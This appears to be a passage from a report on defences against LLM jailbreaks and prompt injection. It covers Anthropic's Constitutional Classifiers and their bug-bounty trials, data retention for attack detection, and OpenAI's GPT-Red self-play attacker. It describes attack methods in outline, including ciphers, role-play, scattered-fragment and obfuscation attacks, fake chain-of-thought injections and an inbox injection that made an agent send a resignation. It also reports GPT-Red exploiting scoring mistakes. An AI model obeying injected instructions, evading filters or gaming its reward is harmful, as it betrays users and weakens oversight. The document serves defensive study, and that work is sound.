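The five attacks take the attacker 1.97 units of effort in total. A developer who had known in advance that four of the five would be role-play could have put all the defensive effort there from the start, and the attacks would have taken 4 units. After five rounds the learner is catching up but still well behind that result, largely because attacking each weak point took no effort the first time.

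Barth and colleagues proved that it always catches up. With a suitable β, which they adjust as the game goes on, the attacker's average profit per round over T rounds exceeds the profit against any fixed defence by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log|E|}{2T}}+\frac{B\left(\log|E|+\overline{w^{-1}}\right)}{T}$$

|E| is the number of weak points, and the term with the bar is the average of 1/w(e). In the example with two weak points, the gap is at most 0.08 per round after 100 rounds and 0.006 after 10,000. These limits hold for any sequence of attacks, even from an attacker who knows exactly how the defender learns.

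However, the developer must not overreact to the latest attack. If it always moved all its effort there, an attacker who alternated between role-play and codes would never incur a penalty. Splitting the effort evenly between the two from the beginning would have imposed a penalty of 0.5 every time.

Learning from attacks can also work better than preparing for them in advance when the defender doesn't know what attackers want. If only one of twenty equally exposed targets is valuable, a defender who can't tell which one must spread the budget evenly, so the valuable target gets a twentieth of it. A defender who learns from attacks soon finds out which target attackers choose and moves the budget there.

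The result depends on three conditions. The defender must be able to move the budget freely, which a developer can largely do by changing what its filter trains on. No single attack must be catastrophic, because the defender needs a next round to use what it has learned. The defender must also find out after every round which weak points the attack used, although it doesn't need to know how much the attacker gained.

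The proof also leaves out the victims' losses, including those from early attacks. It compares the two defences by the attacker's profit, which is reward minus cost. Both defences face the same attacks, so the rewards cancel out and the comparison depends only on the attacker's costs. The result is therefore that the learner is almost as good as the other defence at making attacks expensive over time.

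### What traffic does not show

In practice, seeing every attack is the hardest condition for the defender to meet. Piet and colleagues' filter recognised only 14% of the effective GCG prompts, so self-training on real traffic containing them would have labelled most as harmless.

Some attacks look harmless even to a careful reader. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the jailbreak behind the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. Programmers often make similar requests. A monitor that checks for toxic answers would be unlikely to flag the conversation, since the answer would be a list of software repairs.

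Other attacks only become visible when someone compares many messages. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that judges each message separately could miss the pattern.

A developer may also have the evidence but never examine it. According to the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's automated monitors check all of the internal output from some common coding tools, but only 0.2% of certain other internal traffic in which models use tools. If a customer-facing service randomly sampled messages at that rate, an attack would have to appear about 350 times before the monitor had an even chance of checking it once.

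Developers of open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, have a more basic problem because they receive no prompts from the downloaded copies. Piet and colleagues assume a service that receives every prompt, and weekly retraining and active monitoring both require one. A developer may run an online version too, but an attacker who has a private copy has little reason to use that version. The developer has to rely on public forums, reports from researchers and its own tests. When it learns of a jailbreak, it can train its next model to resist it, but it can't repair the copies that people already have.

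Open-weight models can also make other developers' traffic less informative. When an attacker first refines a prompt on a downloaded model, the online service never receives the failed attempts that might have revealed the attack before it succeeded.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Even a developer with an online service can't learn from conversations it doesn't keep. Many business customers had zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or the model's answers. In its launch announcement of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that this rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated.

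Anthropic said the data would help it defend against new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and find harmless requests that its filters had blocked by mistake. It promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety, which leaves it free to use the data to improve its filters. There is some evidence that the rule is useful in practice, as rud.is reports that Anthropic had seen criminals use stolen accounts against the customers who owned them, and had caught several only by looking across many requests.

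Only a small group of approved Anthropic staff can read a conversation, and only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system has flagged it. The company logs every access and deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

These limits did not satisfy everyone. On 10 June, Reuters reported, citing The Verge, that Microsoft was restricting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explains that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, and that an investigation might expose Microsoft's confidential information to a rival. Prompts from banks, hospitals and law firms may also contain other people's secrets, and the law may restrict who can read them.

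The objection is serious, and Anthropic acknowledged that the rule carried "real costs for us with customers". The company doesn't say in these announcements how many jailbreaks the stored data has revealed, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the benefit is worth the loss of privacy.

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pushback from businesses and notes that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. Under the new arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the data in cloud storage they control, where Anthropic's automated systems search it for signs of misuse. The warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.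 Anthropic rejected the simpler option of checking each conversation and immediately discarding it, because sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts.

Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models released in November 2026, still lists 30-day retention as the default. Eligible customers can use zero retention until the new system is ready. Filters still check these customers' messages as they arrive, but if a jailbreak gets past the filters, Anthropic has no stored conversation to show how it did so. The new system could restore some of that information, though customers may hesitate to share an attack example that contains their confidential data.

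Thirty days is also a short time for studying an attack that spreads slowly. The Discord family of jailbreaks took 142 days to reach Reddit. A developer that first heard of it on Reddit and searched its stored traffic would find only the past month's uses. Anthropic (2025) keeps conversations for up to five years if consumers let it train models on them, which would allow a longer search, but only of those consumers' conversations.

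### The delay before a repair

When a developer waits to see attacks in use before updating its filter, the update comes too late for the first victims. Anthropic (2025) described an extortion operation in which a criminal had used Claude against at least 17 organisations. The company banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation and built a filter for this kind of misuse, which could protect later targets but not the organisations already attacked.

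No AI company appears to have published how long it takes to fix a jailbreak after its first use. The available figures cover only part of that time, or concern similar security failures. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours cover only the update. In April 2026, according to rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, then a restricted model. The model was exposed for about two weeks, and Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. This was a theft rather than a jailbreak, but it suggests that detection can take far longer than repair.

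If attackers succeed u times a day, detection takes D days and repair takes R days, the number of successes before the repair is

$$N=u(D+R)$$

If an attack succeeds 20 times a day, and a developer takes two weeks to detect it and one day to repair the filter, it succeeds 300 times in total. Halving the repair time prevents only 10 of these successes, while halving the detection time prevents 140. The difference would be larger for a jailbreak that was spreading, because each extra day would bring more attempts than the last. Under these assumptions, a developer that can already update its filter within a day gains more by finding attacks sooner than by updating faster.

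A much longer delay occurred at Anthropic, where the filters that block help with biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for the outside workers who rate its models' answers. According to rud.is, about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The same setting also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, but Anthropic had kept transcripts and later searched them with another model. Apart from authorised testing, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. Like Redwood Research, the company assumes that serious help with a biological weapon takes many exchanges. If that is wrong, a search like this could come almost a year too late.

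## Filters trained on written rules and generated prompts

Rapid response and weekly retraining both start from attacks that have already happened. A developer can also write a description of what it wants to block and have a language model generate training data from it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used this method to build filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had first tried training the main model to refuse attacks that had worked, but the training didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

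### From rules to training data

The written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list the kinds of content a filter should block and the kinds it should allow. For a filter against chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The allowed list includes school chemistry, medicines and cleaning products. It also includes harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as fake identity papers, because this filter isn't meant to block them.

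Anthropic turns the rules into filters in four steps:

1. A language model that has had no training to refuse writes many requests under each rule.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each request, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Anthropic varies the requests and answers by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes.
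4. It adds a pool of ordinary harmless conversations and trains two filters on the mixture. One reads the user's request and the other reads the model's answer.

The bookshop from the earlier examples could write a rule against revealing the murderer and another that allows recommending similar novels. The first step might produce the plain question "Who killed the colonel?", and the third step might rewrite it as a school quiz with an answer key. The filter would then train on the quiz trick before any customer had tried it, but only if someone at the bookshop already knew about such tricks.

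The allowed list also helps the filter catch attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that including it improved robustness by more than 40%. Developers set a filter's threshold according to how many harmless requests they are willing to block. If the filter can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry, they have to set a lenient threshold, and more attacks get through.

The output filter has to decide while the answer is still appearing, because users expect to see text immediately. After each token (a word or part of a word), it produces a score z, which the function σ converts to a probability that the whole answer is harmful. During training, its prediction at token t is

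$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)+\omega\max_{s\le t}\sigma(z_s)$$

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, shifting the training target from individual token scores to their maximum. The maximum matches how the filter works in use, since one high score ends the answer. Training starts with the individual scores because training on the maximum alone can be unstable, as the filter then learns only from the highest-scoring token. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, only 117 had revealed harmful information by the time the output filter stopped them.

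### Known jailbreaks in the training data

Anthropic used a good deal of knowledge about how attackers work for this method, but didn't need a large collection of real attacks. The rewriting in the third step draws on known jailbreaks. For the first version of the filters, Anthropic also gave a language model descriptions of known techniques and had it write new attacks, some spread over long conversations. These attacks and a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects made up less than 2% of the training samples. Anthropic left both the attacks and the questions out of an improved version because the harmless questions were too similar to forbidden content.

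One of the filters' instructions also concerns the form of a request rather than its content. The input filter must block any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a private language, even if the message is harmless, such as a question about a bookshop's opening hours.

Sharma and colleagues found that training on more kinds of rewriting generally made the filters more robust. They didn't train a version without the jailbreak styles, so their results don't measure how much of the protection depends on those styles. The experiments therefore show that a developer can train these filters without a collection of real attack prompts, though it may still need to know how people attack.

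Adding more attack examples didn't always help. When the researchers trained filters on every generated attack that produced a harmful answer, the filters refused too many harmless requests. Many of these attacks had produced harmful answers that didn't address the original question, so the researchers kept only the attacks whose answers overlapped with an unguarded model's answers. Hu and colleagues had also found that failed attacks made poor training data.

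### The first trial

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and 183 actively took part over two months. They received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all of them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours attacking it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

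A language model graded the answers against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. One report seemed to answer all ten, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter flagged an answer.

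The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless as a product. Many of the partial successes may have been less dangerous than they looked. Participants often rephrased a question until it seemed innocent, or asked for very long answers that matched the checklist because of their length.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated what partial success would be worth to someone carrying out a process with N steps, all of which must work. They assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. Based on their best participant, they gave the attacker a 60% chance of a full answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. On average, a step then succeeds 77% of the time, because 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Compared with an attacker who uses an unguarded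 model, the chance of completing the process falls by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.77}\right)^{N}$$

For 50 steps, this factor is about 36,000. The researchers' own simulation, which takes a median rather than an average, gives roughly 100,000. For ten steps, the factor is only about eight. The model also assumes that a person who gets a poor answer can't recover by asking again, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Still, the model explains why they concentrated on universal jailbreaks, since an attacker who had one would get a full answer at every step and the protection would disappear.

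### Attack success, false positives and cost

The researchers then built a more practical system to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. They used a smaller model for the filters, a longer list of allowed subjects and more varied training data. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude without the filters and 4.4% with them.

Sharma and colleagues assembled 5,681 attempts using disguises absent from the training data to test whether the filters had learned more than the styles in that data. Some were new jailbreaks, including ones designed to get past filters. The paper describes the attempts behind the main result as held out from training, but Anthropic says there were 10,000 of them, more than the 5,681 with new disguises, so some may have used familiar ones.

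The output filters did better on the unfamiliar attempts. One reason may be that a new disguise changes the request more than the answer, which still has to contain the information the attacker wants. Sharma and colleagues also suspect that these jailbreaks made the model's answers worse and therefore more suspicious. If so, these attempts were easier to catch than an attack whose disguise leaves the answers intact.

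The filters increased refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. This increase was not statistically significant. The filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The burden on chemists is much larger than average. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions. Among equally robust filters, larger ones generally made fewer of these mistakes.

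### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by these filters. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and 13,960 people tried it. Anthropic based its main figures on the 339 who passed at least one level, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

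Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants (one of them a team of two) did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the prompt to some of the other questions. The other two didn't meet its criteria. Around 9 February, before Anthropic had finished reviewing the entries, The Decoder reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

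Anthropic's later paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak. This probably refers to the public challenge, which also offered prizes, since Sharma and colleagues report no universal jailbreaks in their two-month trial.

The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones. Sharma and colleagues had named ciphers and role-play among the techniques used in the earlier trial, and Anthropic had trained the input filter specifically to block ciphers. So at least some of the successful attacks were new versions of known techniques, and knowing the general technique hadn't been enough to stop them.

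The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in a live service it could have updated them as attacks appeared. It paid $55,000 for the four winning entries and said it would use what it had learned in later versions.

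### The successor of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, in general terms, two weaknesses that further testing revealed in the first generation of filters. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking text and has the model reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer. For instance, a bookshop customer could ask the assistant to call every character by the name of a flower, then ask who committed the murder. A filter that reads only the answer, "the tulip", cannot detect that it names the murderer.

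Disguises like these can also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of the questions on a difficult science test under normal conditions, but only 32% with one attack and 49% with another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's main fix was to replace the two filters with a single exchange classifier, which checks each part of the answer together with the request and so can connect "the tulip" with the agreement about flowers. The researchers used the existing input filter as the exchange classifier without special training, so the improvement came mostly from giving the filter more of the conversation as input.

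Reading every exchange with a large filter increased the compute used for filtering by half. To reduce this, the researchers added a first filter that uses less compute, checks every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to the large filter. If the large filter uses one unit of compute per exchange, the first filter uses a third of a unit, and a tenth of exchanges are passed on, the average is 0.43 units per exchange. Many false alarms are acceptable from the first filter because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

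In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a formula applied to the activations that the main model already computes while writing its answer. With h for these activations at token t, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot h_t+b)$$

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The calculation takes almost no extra computing. For one open model from Google, the researchers estimate about 377,000 operations per token for the probe, compared with eight billion for a small separate filter. In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the two scores:

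$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{filter}}$$

The probe and the separate filter tended to make different mistakes, so an attack that deceived one was less likely to deceive both.

Anthropic tested four systems with paid attackers. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

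| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks reported to answer all eight | Filtering cost (first generation = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

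The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions.

The count of universal jailbreaks depends on the definition. The paper first defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The one high-risk attack on the final system got answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it seems to qualify. Anthropic's statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak is correct only if the definition requires answers to all eight. The table's zero for the two-stage filter counts only jailbreaks found in the bounty. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

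The zero for the final system is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attackers made far fewer attempts than they had against the first generation. If attacks on all eight questions were as common per attempt as before, the expected number and the chance of finding none would be

$$\lambda=4\times\frac{198{,}000}{695{,}000}\approx1.14,\qquad e^{-\lambda}\approx0.32$$

A system no better than the first would therefore also have produced zero about a third of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined. Attackers found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first generation, so the rate fell by more than half. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic changed some of the questions and the rewards between trials. It also gave the later attackers sample questions with marking schemes, which should have made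 their task easier.

How much false positives fell also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% with the final system. The drop is about 32% when measured against the first-generation filters in Anthropic's later trial, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. The reduction in cost is much clearer, since the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, while the filters in the 2025 paper added 23.7%.

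### How much the repairs depended on attackers

The exchange classifier is good evidence that filters which judge content need fewer attack examples. For the successor, Anthropic still generated the training data from written rules, and closed much of the gap by letting the filter read requests and answers together. An attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but the model has to produce the forbidden information in some form for the attack to be useful. If a filter can recognise that information in context, a developer doesn't need examples of every disguise.

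Anthropic needed attackers to find the gap in its filters. It had trained one filter on requests and another on answers, and attackers succeeded by hiding information in the connection between a request and its answer. Writing more rules about weapons probably wouldn't have revealed this, because the weakness was in what each filter was given to check. To fix a weakness like this, a few attacks that the developer understands may be more useful than thousands that it only adds to the training data.

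Anthropic also used attack examples more directly. It set the threshold of one first-stage filter to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing. It compared designs using about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose exchanges it had never used to train filters. This implies it had trained filters on other attackers' exchanges, though the paper doesn't report how many or how much they helped. In later trials, it added explicit terms on storing and using participants' data.

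Generated data can therefore replace many of the attacks a developer would otherwise need for training, but it is a poor substitute for people who try to break the trained filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* similarly warns that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may fit their filters too closely to a limited set of cases. Human attackers also found faults that no training data would have fixed, such as the software error in the first trial. Anthropic also learns how its systems fail by running more powerful filters after the fact to look for possible and attempted jailbreaks.

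### New rules for Fable 5's biology filter

Attack examples matter less when the problem is that a filter blocks harmless requests. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Blocked questions went to a less capable model. The broad filter let the company release Fable 5 for other uses without waiting weeks or months for a more precise one, but it also blocked questions from people who wanted to understand a blood test.

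Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how the company narrowed the filter. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to set out permitted uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the filter and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained filter diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model.

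The announcement doesn't mention any attack examples in the new training data. Rewriting the rules was a natural fix because Anthropic could describe the requests it wanted to allow. Users have little reason to disguise a question about their symptoms, so invented examples should be fairly close to real ones.

The update may also have made the filter easier to get past. Anthropic deliberately had the old filter block many harmless questions as a wide safety margin, as it also did for cybersecurity. With a narrower margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the filter could come closer to dangerous material. The announcement includes no results from attacks on the new filter, so outsiders can't tell how much protection Anthropic gave up, if any.

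Fable 5 still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it is unsuitable for professional biology and drug development. The same question can come from a vaccine researcher or from someone building a weapon, and better rules or more attack examples would not help the filter tell them apart. Anthropic plans to give researchers in these fields access through a separate programme for trusted users.

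## GPT-Red, an AI model trained to attack its developer's models

Anthropic generated most of the training data for its filters, but it still needed people to attack the finished filters. OpenAI has tried to automate this step too, by training AI models to attack its other models, mainly through prompt injection.

### The attacker built for the Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an agent mode in which a model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. An instruction hidden in a page could make the model forward private documents or send money. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that tries to find such instructions before criminals do.

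OpenAI trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Before settling on an attack, GPT-Red could test it in a simulator that returned the targeted agent's actions and full reasoning. It used them to revise the attack and test it again. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to the public, so GPT-Red had an advantage over outsiders.

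In one demonstration, the attacker put an email containing an instruction in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instruction, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI writes that the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in external reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025.

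OpenAI calls this a rapid response loop. Unlike the method that Peng and colleagues tested, it can start from an attack that the company found itself. When OpenAI sees attackers using a new technique, it can also feed that technique into the loop and imitate it.

### How the attacker and the defenders train together

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026. They argue that existing collections of attacks from human testers, other models and real traffic are too small, so a model trained on them soon overfits to their patterns and stays vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

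GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it by self-play, which means that the attacker and a group of defender models learn by competing with one another. Each round has six steps:

1. A program picks a defender and an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results.
2. It picks a place where the attacker may insert something, and a goal, such as making the defender post a secret key to a website.
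3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, studies the results and submits a final version.
4. Automated checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules of the scenario.
5. The defender carries on with its task, with the attack in place.
6. The program scores both models, and training adjusts each according to its score.

In simplified form, the rewards for a prompt injection are

$$R_{\text{attacker}}=V\,S,\qquad R_{\text{defender}}=(1-S)\,C$$

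V is 1 if the attack obeyed the rules, S is 1 if it achieved its goal, and C is 1 if the defender completed the user's task. Otherwise each is 0. Suppose the bookshop's assistant is summarising customers' emails, and one email contains a hidden instruction to reveal the staff discount code. The attacker gets its reward if the assistant reveals the code. The defender gets its reward only if it delivers the summary without the code. If it refuses to read any emails, neither model gets a reward, so the defender can't succeed by refusing to do the task.

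GPT-Red must follow a threat model, a statement of what a realistic attacker could know and control. It can change one response from a tool, such as one search result, or a few unimportant files, but not protected files, such as a user's standing instructions for a coding agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will replace, and it can query the defender a limited number of times. Some scenarios also limit the length or format of the attack.

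OpenAI made most of these scenarios by converting tasks it already used to train its models. The scenarios cover web browsing, email and calendars, programming, and tools supplied by outside developers. In some, GPT-Red has to put its instruction inside an image, such as a coffee shop receipt.

Training against a group of defenders was important. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist prompt injection, discusses the same tendency and notes that recent methods counter it by encouraging differences in wording, which doesn't guarantee a different strategy. Wallace and colleagues instead trained an early attacker against nine models with different weaknesses. Its successful attacks on one model often failed on the others, which suggests it had learned to look for each model's particular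 flaws.

The best evidence that self-play helps comes from a controlled experiment with a small model from the GPT-5 series. The researchers trained copies of it against three attackers: an ordinary model instructed to attack, the same model given the ability to test its attacks first, and an attacker that learned during training. Training against the attacker that learned produced the most robust model, and did so fastest.

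Self-play also rewards attackers for exploiting mistakes in the scoring. In one scenario, the defender was told never to use certain kinds of symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The scoring program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols and recorded a successful attack. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploited such ambiguous cases. OpenAI later improved the scoring, but any dataset made this way may include "attacks" where it is unclear whether the defender broke a rule.

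### What the published figures compare

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (15 July 2026) gives four main results. Three of them involve GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

| Result | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 84% against 13% | The share of scenarios in which GPT-Red and human attackers succeeded against GPT-5.1 |
| Above 95%, then below 10% | The success rate of one newly found class of attack on GPT-5.1 and on GPT-5.6 Sol |
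| 0.05% | The share of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Six times fewer failures | GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's best released model of four months earlier, on its hardest test of direct prompt injection |

In a direct prompt injection, the user types an instruction that conflicts with the developer's. For example, a customer might try to make the bookshop's assistant reveal how a book ends.

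The first result shows that GPT-Red is a strong attacker. The test used scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, which differed from those GPT-Red trained on. But some of its lead over the human attackers came from its tools. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test attacks on the defender first. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

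The second result concerns "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the inserted text imitates the notes a model writes while reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. An early version of GPT-Red found this class of attack. The paper gives slightly different figures, equivalent to a fall from 94.8% to 4.1%. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI knew about the attack before it finished training GPT-5.6, so the result is evidence that it fixed a known weakness, not that the model resists unknown attacks. Other researchers independently found the same attack at about the same time, so an in-house attacker can find at least some of what outsiders find, without OpenAI having to wait for them to publish it.

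GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also differ in many ways besides GPT-Red, so comparing them measures several generations of work, of which the final GPT-Red was one part. That work included earlier versions of the attacker, which OpenAI had used to train each release since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement.

The 0.05% figure is a rate per query, so it can't be compared directly with the 84% figure, which is a rate per scenario. When OpenAI added GPT-Red results to the GPT-5.6 system card in August, it explained that it divides successful attacks by total queries to the defender. If an attacker makes 20 queries in each of 100 scenarios, and succeeds once in 75 of them and never in the rest, it has broken 75% of the scenarios, but its success rate per query is only 3.75%.

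TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the model reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. That was about 75 times the rate for direct attacks, and indirect attacks are the ones that threaten users who have done nothing wrong. The 3.77% rate doesn't measure how many scenarios GPT-Red eventually broke. OpenAI ran these tests without the other safeguards around its products, so a real attacker should succeed less often.

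Any test that uses the attacker from training has a more basic limit. OpenAI can measure only the damage from attacks that GPT-Red finds, and the best possible attacker could do much more damage. If GPT-Red's success rate falls towards zero, the defender has learned to resist GPT-Red, and OpenAI needs a better attacker to find out more.

Wallace and colleagues tried to make their tests harder than the training. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some sets of tasks out of training, including all the agentic coding scenarios. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these tests. Scoring errors probably account for some of the failures, but the failure rates are far above 0.05%, and they are better evidence of how the training generalises.

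### Tests with attacks from outside

The most relevant test of whether GPT-Red can replace outside examples uses attacks written by people. Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6, and none counted as successful after a person corrected one scoring error. But the attackers wrote these prompts before GPT-5.6 existed, so they couldn't adapt them to it. The test also wasn't very demanding, since GPT-5.1 had already resisted the human attackers in 87% of the scenarios.

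OpenAI's next system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers an updated version released on 6 August and adds little. Its prompt injection test consists of known attacks on connected services such as email. The updated Sol resisted all of them, but so had GPT-5.5 Instant in an earlier version.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model released in September, has better evidence. For the card, the security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from early 2026 rounds of its prompt injection arena. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had resisted every attack from the 2025 competition, but it was vulnerable to many attacks collected only a few months later. The two tests differ in their scenarios and number of attempts, but Sol's results are a good reason not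 to treat a perfect score on old attacks as lasting protection.

The same card makes it possible to compare progress against GPT-Red with progress against outsiders. The success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell from 3.77% on Sol to 0.21% on Astra, an 18-fold reduction. If Gray Swan's 15 attempts were independent, the success rate p of a single attempt would satisfy

$$1-(1-p)^{15}=0.27$$

for Sol, which gives p ≈ 2.1%. The same calculation for Astra gives about 0.6%, a reduction of three and a half times. The comparison is rough, because the scenarios differ and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on. Still, it fits what one would expect if a model improves most against the attacker it trains with. An improvement of three and a half times against other people's attacks is still valuable.

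Gray Swan's attacks were also several months old when it replayed them. The Astra card's prompt injection results don't include a test in which people attacked the finished model and adapted to its responses.

For jailbreaks, OpenAI kept some automated attackers out of the training. One of these attackers produced half the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak test, and OpenAI reports high refusal rates. Astra also did better than earlier models against separate attackers that adapt over a conversation. This is decent evidence that the training generalises, although OpenAI also built these attackers, and they may share some blind spots with the ones used in training.

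### The universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

The training that made GPT-5.6 Sol resistant to prompt injection helped much less against jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. The original source appears to be a short passage about tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026.

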